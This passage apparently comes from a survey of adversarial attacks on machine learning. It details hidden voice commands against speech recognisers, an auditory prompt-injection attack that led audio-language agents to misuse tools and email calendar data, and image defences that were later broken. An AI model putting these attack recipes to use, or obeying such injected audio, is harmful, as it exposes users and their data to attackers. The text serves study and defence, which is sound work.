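where the subscript 1 means adding up the absolute differences. The formula can't be exactly what the computer optimised. State numbers are only labels, so state 5760 need not sound any more like 5761 than like 100. The most probable state also changes in jumps, so the attack presumably used the network's probabilities instead.

This approach avoids the alignment problem that Carlini and Wagner solved with the CTC loss, because the spoken command already shows which state belongs in each frame. The drawback is that the states are specific to Kaldi.

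### Surviving the loudspeaker

Songs altered in this way typically failed when a loudspeaker played them, mainly because the loudspeaker and the microphone distort the sound. Yuan and colleagues first tried to measure this distortion. They played songs in a very quiet room, recorded them, lined up each recording with the original and subtracted one from the other. They used songs rather than silence because a loudspeaker's noise may depend on what it is playing.

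If the measured noise n is added during the search, the goal becomes ‖g(x + δ + n) − b‖₁, and the resulting song may work only with the equipment used for the measurement. The team therefore replaced the measured noise with random numbers between −N and N. This method resembles expectation over transformation with noise as the only transformation, so it does not model echoes. A larger N made the attack more reliable but made the song less like the original and more like the spoken command.

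The team used 26 songs and 12 commands, such as "Echo, open the front door", and made over 200 altered songs. When they gave Kaldi the files directly, it recognised every command. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average power of the song with that of the perturbation, was between 14 and 18.6 dB. Carlini and Wagner compared peaks instead. At 14 dB, the perturbation has 4% of the song's power and 20% of its amplitude.

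For the loudspeaker test, the team placed an iPhone 6S 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker in a large meeting room and passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi. They did this because they knew of no commercial voice assistant that ran on Kaldi. The table shows the share of words that Kaldi recognised.

| Command | Portable speaker | Laptop | Broadcast speaker | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
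| "Echo, ask Capital One to make a credit card payment" | 90% | 82% | 72% | 1.7 dB |
| "Okay Google, call 110119120" | 96% | 60% | 70% | 1.3 dB |

A phone call goes to the right number only if every digit is correct. If each of the second command's 12 words independently had a 96% chance of being recognized correctly, the whole command would succeed 61% of the time. With a 60% chance per word, it would almost never succeed. The true rates may be higher because errors probably cluster in the same few attempts. An attacker can also repeat the command several times in one song.

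The added noise made the perturbation much stronger. At a song-to-perturbation ratio of 1.7 dB, the perturbation has about two thirds (10^-0.17) of the song's power, compared with 4% or less in the files.

### What listeners noticed

Yuan and colleagues asked 204 online workers to listen to altered songs. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds and contained a command four or five seconds long. In the versions made for direct input, the share of listeners who heard something abnormal ranged from 15% for soft music to 28% for rock. In the versions made for loudspeakers, it averaged 65%. About 40% attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or said it sounded like a radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself. Nobody identified a word of any command, even after playing a song several times.

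When the team used silence as the "song", the attack still worked, but without music to cover it, the result sounded much like the spoken command. When they played only the difference between an altered song and the original, the attack failed. They concluded that parts of the song combine with the perturbation to form the phonemes that Kaldi recognises.

### Other recognisers, YouTube and radio

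The team also tried their songs on products from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech-recognition company. "Open the door" and "good night" worked every time, both as files sent to an online transcription service and through a loudspeaker aimed at a phone running iFLYTEK's voice-typing app. "Airplane mode on" scored 66% on the service and never worked on the app. The app also transcribed "open the door" from a YouTube video playing half a metre away and from a song broadcast to an FM radio. The app only typed the words, so these tests show that the sound can spread through online video and radio, but not that a device would carry out the command.

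None of the songs worked on DeepSpeech. The team then applied Carlini and Wagner's attack to ten of them until DeepSpeech transcribed the commands, which Kaldi still recognised. One file can therefore fool two very different recognisers if the attacker knows how both work.

### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A perturbation's strength in decibels is a poor guide to whether anyone will hear it. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. For example, a 60 dB tone at 1 kHz can hide a faint tone at a slightly higher frequency that would be audible on its own. To save space, MP3 compression calculates a masking threshold for each short stretch of time and each band of frequencies, and discards detail below it. An attacker can use the same thresholds to decide where to put a perturbation.

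Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did this in an attack on Kaldi. At each time t and frequency k, they calculated how much room was left:

H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ

H is the masking threshold and D is the strength of the perturbation, both in decibels. The attack scales down the gradient where little room is left and sets it to zero where there is none. The constant λ lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen amount. If the threshold is 50 dB and the perturbation is 42 dB, there is 8 dB of room with λ = 0. If the threshold is 20 dB and the perturbation is 25 dB, there is room only if λ is more than 5.

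They also used a tool in Kaldi to find the timing that best fitted the target sentence to the original recording. With λ = 20 and 500 steps, this reduced the word error rate for the target sentence from 64% to 36%. With up to 5,000 steps, the attack produced the exact sentence in 91 to 98 of 100 attempts, depending on λ and the type of recording.

Twenty-two non-native English speakers transcribed original and altered recordings in a soundproofed room. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. The only words they wrote down from the hidden sentences were common ones, such as "is" and "the", that were also in the originals. They recognised no speech even when they heard the perturbation alone. In a separate test, listeners who could compare the recordings usually rated the original's sound quality higher, so masking did not hide all of the noise.

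Schönherr and colleagues tested only audio files, without playing them through the air. They also examined the software of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it uses Kaldi, but they did not attack the device.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Lingvo, a recogniser that uses a neural network from start to finish. They minimised

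loss(x + δ, t) + α · average over k of max( strength of δ at k − threshold at k, 0 )

where t is now the target sentence. The second term is zero wherever the perturbation stays below the threshold, however strong it is. Minimising both terms from the start proved difficult, so they first searched for a small perturbation in the same way as Carlini and Wagner. They then removed the limit on its peak and pushed it below the threshold, raising α when the attack was succeeding and lowering it when the attack failed.

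As files, all 1,000 altered recordings produced the chosen sentence. The table shows how online listeners judged a sample of 100.

| Judgement | Original recording | With masking | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains noise | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

When listeners had to choose the more natural of two recordings, they preferred the original to the masked version 66% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Someone who hears the recording once is therefore unlikely to notice anything, but a direct comparison sometimes reveals the change.

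### Simulating the room

Echoes can destroy a carefully shaped perturbation. If a wall reflects sound back two samples later at half its strength, a perturbation of 0.2 at one sample adds 0.1 to the sample where the echo arrives. This cancels a perturbation of −0.1 there.

A room's impulse response is what a microphone in the room would record after a single sharp click, including all the echoes. A computer can convolve any recording with this response, adding up delayed and weakened copies of the sound, to simulate how the recording would sound in that room. Convolution is a weighted sum, so the attacker can easily compute gradients through it.

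Yakura and Sakuma, in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, used this to make DeepSpeech transcribe short phrases from sound played in a real room. They minimised the average, over many impulse responses h and samples of random noise w, of

loss( h ∗ (x + band(δ)) + w, t ) + c · ‖δ‖

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution. The function "band" keeps only frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary loudspeakers and microphones handle well. The 615 impulse responses came from public databases, so the attacker does not need to visit the victim's room.

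The researchers hid three phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City. They played each clip ten times from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and ten times over FM radio. For every combination of phrase and music, they found a version that worked all 20 times. The table shows each version's signal-to-noise ratio and, in brackets, the perturbation's power as a share of the music's.

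| Phrase | Bach | Owl City |
|---|---|---|
| "hello world" | 9.3 dB (12%) | 11.8 dB (7%) |
| "open the door" | 5.3 dB (30%) | 13.4 dB (5%) |
| "ok google" | 0.2 dB (95%) | 2.6 dB (55%) |

These perfect scores are partly a result of selection. The researchers played 500 intermediate versions from each search and, among those that never failed, reported the one with the weakest perturbation, so some of the reported versions may have succeeded partly by luck. The pop song needed weaker perturbations than the cello, probably because a singing voice already contains some of the sounds needed for the command.

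When the researchers left out the simulated rooms' impulse responses but kept the frequency filter and the noise, "hello world" required a perturbation stronger than the music, at −4.2 dB for Bach and −3.8 dB for Owl City. Including the impulse responses reduced the perturbation's power by a factor of about 22 for Bach and 36 for Owl City.

Twenty-five people listened to each clip. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, but nobody made out a hidden phrase. When the listeners then saw a list of eight phrases, no more than two per clip chose the right one, and most said they couldn't tell.

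Qin and colleagues tried hiding whole sentences, and used computer-simulated rooms both to make the altered recordings and to test them. Recordings made without room simulation never worked in the test rooms. Those made with it produced the chosen sentence 63% to 65% of the time, while Lingvo transcribed only 31% of unaltered recordings perfectly in the same rooms. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50%, and listeners still reported noise 83% of the time, compared with 6% for the originals. The team acknowledge that the recordings did not fully work when actually played through the air.

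Later work had more success in real rooms. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks on Kaldi that worked in various rooms the attacker had no access to. Simulated impulse responses produced more robust examples than measured ones. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites another attack that worked from up to six metres away, even without a clear line between loudspeaker and microphone.

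### Commercial assistants

All of these attackers knew the recogniser's weights, which companies such as Google and Amazon keep private. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked commercial assistants using two models they could inspect. One was the Kaldi model from the CommanderSong attack. The other was a small substitute they trained on the target company's transcripts of about 1,500 recordings of synthetic speech. They altered each song using the two models in turn and tested the results on the company's online transcription service. They then played the best ones to the assistant itself, assuming it used a similar recogniser.

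The team tested ten commands on each of Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo. They also played ten phrases aloud, recorded them and sent the recordings to IBM's transcription service. They found a working song for 49 of the 50 commands and phrases, compared with 13 when they used only the Kaldi model. Songs from the CommanderSong attack failed in all 80 attempts on the four assistants.

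A song counted as a success if it worked at least twice in up to 30 plays, so the 49 successes do not mean that the attack worked 98% of the time. In a comparison of eight commands, the songs worked 3 to 9 times out of 10, with the loudspeaker only 5 to 15 cm from the device. The longest reported range is two metres, for "Echo, turn off the light".

For comparison, the researchers running the listening test also mixed ordinary spoken commands into the same songs, adjusting the volume until the assistants obeyed them about as often as the hidden ones. After one hearing, 43% of listeners recognised more than half the words of the ordinary commands. Nobody did so for the altered songs, and 1.4% did after a second hearing, though 16% thought they could hear someone talking. Because of priming, the demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper* suggests playing the songs to people who haven't read about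 the research.

A software update can also stop such an attack. In January 2019, songs made to attack other assistants worked on Apple's Siri, but by July they no longer did. Seven of eight ordinary spoken commands mixed with music also failed, so Chen and colleagues suspect that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music behind it.

By 2021, attackers no longer needed confidence scores or a substitute model. One attack used only the final answers of speech and speaker recognition services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. It succeeded every time when the audio was submitted as files. The perturbations it added were on average 14 dB quieter than the original recordings. A variant for voice-controlled devices sent no queries to the target.

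### Voice agents that can act

Some assistants built on language models can also operate other software. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* describes a 2026 attack called AudioHijack. The attacker controls only a recording that the user asks the assistant to process, such as a song or the audio of a meeting, and does not know what the user will ask.

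The altered recordings made models refuse requests, give false information, send malicious links or misuse tools. They got three open models with tool access to run web searches, download files from a source the attacker controlled and email the user's calendar entries. One model, Voxtral-Mini, carried out the calendar attack only 59% of the time, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

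Attempts to make the commercial voice agents misuse their tools succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's and 65% of the time on a small model from Mistral AI. The researchers had chosen recordings that already worked on openly available versions of these models, so an untested recording would probably do worse. They sent the recordings as files over the internet, so the results do not show that the attack would work through a loudspeaker. They reported the vulnerabilities to both companies.

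## What the attacks assumed about the attacker, and what they showed about real products

Sending a file to a voice agent over the internet is a different threat from playing a song in its owner's kitchen, even if the same model processes both. The table compares the main attacks by what the attacker needs and what the researchers attacked.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge of the model | Input | What a bystander notices | Equipment | Deployed product? |
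|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks on images, 2013–2017 | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Weights | File | Little or nothing | Computer | No |
| Substitute model, 2016 | Any wrong label | Labels from 800 queries | File | Visible noise | Computer | Commercial services running the team's own digit models |
| Random-direction queries, 2018 | Chosen label | Scores or labels | File | Faint noise | Computer, query fees | Google Cloud Vision, one example |
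| Spectacle frames, 2016 | Avoid recognition or impersonate | Weights | Worn object | Patterned glasses | Colour printer | No |
| Turtle, 2017 | Chosen label | Weights | Object | Odd colouring | 3D printer | No |
| Adversarial patch, 2017 | Chosen label | Weights of similar models | Object | Conspicuous sticker | Printer | Some effect on a phone app |
| Stop-sign stickers, 2017 | Chosen sign | Weights | Object | Apparent graffiti | Printer | No |
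| Noise commands, 2016 | Command | Transcripts only | Sound in a room | Loud, partly intelligible noise | Loudspeaker | Two phones |
| Noise commands for Sphinx, 2016 | Command | All parameters | Sound in a room | Noise | Loudspeaker | No |
| DolphinAttack, 2017 | Command | None | Ultrasound in a room | The device's response | Ultrasonic loudspeaker | 16 models of device |
| Altered recordings, 2018 | Chosen sentence | Weights | File | Slight noise | Graphics card | No |
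| CommanderSong, 2018 | Command | Weights | File or sound in a room | Noisy song | Loudspeaker | A voice-typing app, two of three phrases |
| Devil's Whisper, 2020 | Command | Transcripts, plus an open model | Sound in a room | Noisy song | Loudspeaker | Four assistants |
| Light Commands, 2020 | Command | None | Light on the microphone | Spot of light | Laser, lens | 17 devices |

Nearly all the attacks that needed a model's weights targeted models that the researchers had trained or downloaded. The attacks that controlled commercial phones and speakers mostly used no gradients. The exception is Devil's Whisper, which used gradients from a substitute model.

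Tests on real systems remained uncommon. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, and only 20% included experiments on real systems. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* describes attacks on cloud image services that worked less well than earlier papers had reported, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in those papers. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) lists three obstacles for a real attacker: image compression may interfere with the attack, the provider may notice the queries, and people may notice strong noise.

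Fooling one component may not affect the whole system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that made over 70% of detections fail could still have no effect on a complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans its route.

### Why researchers assume full knowledge

Few outsiders have a company's model weights, but researchers usually test defences against an attacker who has them. They follow a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for cryptography in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defence that depends on secret weights fails when they leak, and the defender may not find out about the leak. A model that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands anyone who knows less and can make only the same changes to the input.

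Outsiders can sometimes get hold of a product's secret details. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe a face-recognition service whose badly configured web server left its training data and code open to anyone. In another case, outsiders took apart the antivirus program Cylance, which anyone could buy, and found the list it used to avoid flagging harmless software. Adding text from that list to malicious files got them past the detector.

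Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion impractical against an average company, because an intruder with that much access usually has an easier option. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. They also cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

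They then calculate when a company should accept a less accurate model in exchange for robustness. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The error rates are then

ordinary: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p  robust: 1 − A + z

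and they are equal when z = p × A. If A is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the same reasoning allows a loss of about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad, and they recommend robust models for banks, governments and companies whose models other firms build on. It is sound to assume that the attacker has full knowledge when testing a defence, but real attackers are unlikely to have it.

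### The dispute over small perturbations

Small norm budgets became standard largely because they make testing easy. A tester needs to know the right answer for every altered picture. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies, so a computer can score thousands of pictures without anyone looking at them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-change setting as a toy problem in 2014 and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

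Well over fifty papers on defences adopted the same rules, and many presented them as a matter of security. Gilmer and colleagues object that a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. For example, shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by one pixel completely changes every pixel along the edges of the stripes, but the picture looks the same.

Their main objection is that real attackers seldom need to hide the change. They looked for a product whose attacker would have to make an imperceptible change and found no convincing example. In the cases that other papers used as motivation, the attacker had easier means:

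- **Stop signs.** An attacker can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.
- **Face recognition.** At a guarded entrance, a good prosthetic disguise could fool both the camera and the guard, whereas patterned glasses fool only the camera.
- **Number plates.** A driver can use a retractable cover, fake mud or a spray sold to make plates unreadable in photographs. These also work when a person checks the picture.
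- **Cheques.** Ordinary forgery may work better than altering a cheque so that a machine misreads the amount, because a bank clerk who compares the cheque with the transaction would spot the difference.

Other attackers have a cooperative audience, so they don't need to hide their changes. People watching an illegal stream of a boxing match don't mind if the pirate crops the picture to get past a copyright filter. Hiding a command to a voice assistant makes more sense, but only if someone is close enough to hear it and the assistant doesn't confirm it aloud.

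Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best MNIST defence of the time, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, and many defences made this easier by increasing the error rate on such images.

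The usual reply is that small perturbations are a minimum test. An attacker who may change a picture in any way that preserves its content may also change it imperceptibly, so a model that fails on imperceptible changes also fails against that attacker, provided the attacker knows enough to find those changes. Goodfellow disagreed with part of his co-authors' argument on similar grounds, arguing in a separate passage of the paper that for security, the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. The fast gradient sign method reaches only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but it reliably finds errors there.

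The reply is right about what a secure model must withstand, but the MNIST experiment shows that passing the test is not enough. A product can be reasonably secure even when its model is not. For example, Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a voice assistant could notify its owner of every command. Their stop-sign comparison has a weakness, because a missing sign endangers human drivers and someone will probably report it, while a few stickers might stay up for weeks. They accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and is easier to deny, but they see this as an advantage for the attacker, not a requirement.

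### What the press reported in May 2018

*Alexa and Siri Can Hear This Hidden Command. You Can't* (Smith, 2018), published in the New York Times on 10 May 2018, reported that researchers at Berkeley could embed commands in music or speech. An Amazon Echo might detect an instruction to add something to a shopping list while people heard an orchestra.

The work was Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, which succeeded only when the recogniser received the altered file directly. They had not made an Echo or an iPhone obey an altered recording. The fuller text of the article, which the Australian broadcaster SBS republished, names DeepSpeech as the software that transcribed the hidden commands, but does not mention that the recordings failed when played through a loudspeaker. Carlini told the newspaper only that he was confident he could attack any smart device "in time".

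The headline was accurate for ultrasound attacks, since DolphinAttack had controlled both Siri and Alexa in 2017. The article also covered that line of research, and the confusion came from combining the two kinds of attack.

Other outlets added errors. Android Police wrote that the 2016 team had sent unheard commands to devices like Google Home and Amazon Echo, but the team had used two phones, and anyone nearby could hear the noise. A Slashdot summary described "subsonic commands hidden in radio music", although subsonic sound is too low to hear and none of these attacks used it. *Undetectable Commands for Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa Raise Serious Security Risks* (Morris, 2018) did mention that the demonstrations took place in laboratories.

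The New York Times article, as quoted in the newsletter NextDraft, also claimed that researchers could make a self-driving car swerve or speed up by putting small stickers on road signs. In Eykholt and colleagues' sticker experiments, the classifier that misread the signs did not control the car.

### What attackers do in practice

Criminals alter images to fool classifiers, but the documented methods are crude. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from two Chinese social networks, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and found over 4,000 pornographic advertisements that had been altered to get past automatic filters. The advertisers had blurred the pictures, added noise or texture, or turned them grey to defeat detectors that look for skin colour. People could easily see the changes, but that did not matter as long as the pictures still attracted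 customers.

Of these images, 35.6% got past all four detectors the team tried, including Google's and Baidu's. The team counted only images that had fooled at least one detector, so this figure is not the advertisers' overall success rate. Yuan and colleagues knew of no real attack that used the nearly invisible perturbations described in research papers.

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for such attacks. The database then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and they got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". When they presented the work in 2023, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples.

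They also examined a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of them, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it or other parts of the page in 20. None of the tricks required gradients, and some pages combined several.

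The researchers could not rule out that someone had used gradients, since a finished picture rarely shows how it was made. The analysts also see only pages that leave the detector uncertain, so the sample would miss an adversarial example that made the detector confident a phishing page was harmless.

Part of the explanation is that a classifier is often only one of several obstacles. Facebook's spam defences first look for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then use classifiers to examine the content. Many black-box attacks require sending thousands of slightly different pictures in a short time, which the first check would probably stop. A blocked user cannot tell which check was responsible, and so learns little that would help with the next attempt.

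The number of queries is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two used 320 queries but finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see what their rivals would do. Another contestant, working alone, finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Both entrants relied mainly on their knowledge of web pages.

In 2025, Raff and colleagues examined eight prominent "real-world" cases and found that most were academic experiments or flaws that outsiders had reported to the companies involved. The clearest crime was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that brought in $77 million. The criminals passed a face check by impersonating real people with stolen photographs and deepfakes, not by adding a computed perturbation.

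The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes emails that got past both traditional and AI filters because they contained hidden harmless text, a variant of the padding spammers were already using in 2004. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection systems, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection.

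None of these studies documents a criminal using a gradient-based perturbation against an image classifier or a hidden command against a voice assistant. The evidence on voice assistants is much thinner, because the detailed investigations covered phishing, online advertising and malware. Victims who hear nothing unusual may also never report an attack.

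## Image defences that were published and then broken

Researchers have written hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers. Most of the defences train the classifier in a special way, add a detector that rejects suspicious images, or clean each image before classification. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later tests showed to be ineffective. According to the paper, the most common mistake was to hide the gradient from the attacker, which made the standard attacks fail but did not remove the adversarial examples.

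### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink a network. A large network labels the training images with probabilities, and a small network learns from those labels. Probabilities hold more information than a single label, since a 7 that looks slightly like a 1 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used distillation to make the second one harder to attack.

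They changed the softmax function by dividing every logit z by a constant T, the temperature:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all classes j)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, but 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0% at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature.
2. Use it at the same temperature to compute probabilities for every training image.
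3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The team tested the defence with the saliency-map attack, which could change up to 112 pixels. The table shows how often the attack produced the chosen label.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
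| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. It also shrank the gradients. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues concluded that distillation had made the network's output smoother, so an attacker would have to change an image more to alter its label.

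Carlini and Wagner found a different cause. Because the softmax divides the logits by 100 during training, the second network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. Once the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales these larger logits down. In the three-class example, the logits become 200, 100 and 0, and the probability of the last class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds both that probability and its gradient to zero.

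Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the boundary between the classes stays in place. The attacker only needs a usable gradient, and the Carlini-Wagner attack gets one by using the logits instead of the probabilities. It produced the chosen label for every image under all three norms. The average ℓ2 change needed for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. A change of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 amounts to only about three of the 255 brightness levels per value.

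Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change their attack required. When they ran the saliency-map attack on the same task, its success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. The original measurements were therefore correct, but they reflected a weakness of the saliency-map attack.

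Dividing the logits by T before the softmax restores the gradients and makes the old L-BFGS attack work again. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the same correction, for reasons that remain unexplained.

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one. Examples that barely fooled the first network often failed on the second. When they required the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least 40, nearly all the examples transferred. A margin of 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks.

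*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* reported the first break in July 2016, eight months after the defence appeared. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could now evade it. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for images about which the first network is uncertain. They tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. An optimisation attack could still evade the variant at some settings.

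### Ten detectors

A detector only has to flag an altered image, which seemed easier than labelling it correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, some checked for unusual statistics in the image or inside the classifier, and others compared the classifier's outputs before and after blurring the image or adding randomness.

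They tried up to three attackers on each detector:

- One doesn't know that the detector exists and attacks only the classifier.
- One knows the detector completely and tries to fool both at once.
- One knows how the defender trained the detector but has no access to it, and so trains a copy and relies on transfer.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who ignored them. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors got past all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as MNIST digits.

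The gap was large for two of the detectors. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it on altered images. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell altered images from ordinary ones. On MNIST, the two detectors caught 98.5% and 98%, respectively, of Carlini-Wagner examples made by an attacker who ignored them.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked Grosse's network directly, treating the eleventh class like any other wrong answer. They succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. For Gong's detector, they joined the two networks into one by inventing an eleventh logit:

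(detector's score + 1) × largest class logit

A positive detector score means "altered". If the largest class logit is 2, a detector score of 0.5 makes the eleventh logit 3, which is higher than every class logit, while a score of −0.5 makes it 1, which is lower than the largest. An image that gets the target label from this combined network has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. The standard attack found such images every time, with an average change of 2.31.

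The choice of loss function matters because, as in the original attack, no constant c works well if the loss varies too much during the search. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much stronger than it is. A designer whose one adaptive attack fails may have written a poor attack.

They also warn against testing only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Grosse's and Gong's detectors failed even without an adaptive attack, since catching 70% of altered images meant rejecting 40% of ordinary ones.

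### MagNet and the secret copy

Meng and Chen trained *MagNet* (2017) only on normal images so that it would not depend on any particular attack. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal digits reproduces a normal digit well and a strange one badly, so MagNet rejects any image with a large reconstruction error. It reconstructs each remaining image, which should remove small perturbations, and passes the result to the classifier.

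MagNet's designers assumed a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier's weights and that MagNet protects it, but not the autoencoders' weights. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random. The designers did not claim that MagNet would stop an attacker who knows everything.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept to these rules and trained 32 autoencoders of their own. They then looked for a perturbation that would get past all of their copies, by minimising

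‖δ‖² + c · sum of g(Rⱼ(x + δ)) + d · sum of max( Dⱼ(x + δ) − τⱼ, 0 )

Rⱼ(x + δ) is the image as copy j reconstructs it, and g measures how far the classifier is from giving it the target label. Dⱼ is the detector's error for that copy, and τⱼ is the threshold above which the copy rejects the image. The last term is zero when no copy rejects the image. The attackers set the copies' thresholds to reject 1% of normal images, while the real defender rejected only 0.1%, so an image that passed the copies had some margin below the defender's threshold.

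The resulting images fooled the defender's MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The secret weights gave little protection because autoencoders trained for the same job behave alike.

The same paper broke two other defences with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. One trains the network on noisy images and limits how strongly each unit can respond. The other, APE-GAN, uses a separate network to clean images, but the attack fooled that network too. On average, the cleaned images were further from the originals (a distance of 5.8) than the adversarial images were (4.3). Carlini and Wagner write that all three defences increase the change needed to fool the classifier by about 30%, but the increases they measured range from 6% for APE-GAN on MNIST to 67% for APE-GAN on CIFAR-10. None was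 enough to stop the attack.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

By 2018, designers routinely tested their defences with iterative attacks, and several reported that these attacks failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine such defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They excluded two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security.

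Seven of the nine relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence prevents an attacker from computing a useful gradient. They found three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or one that causes numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence makes random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.
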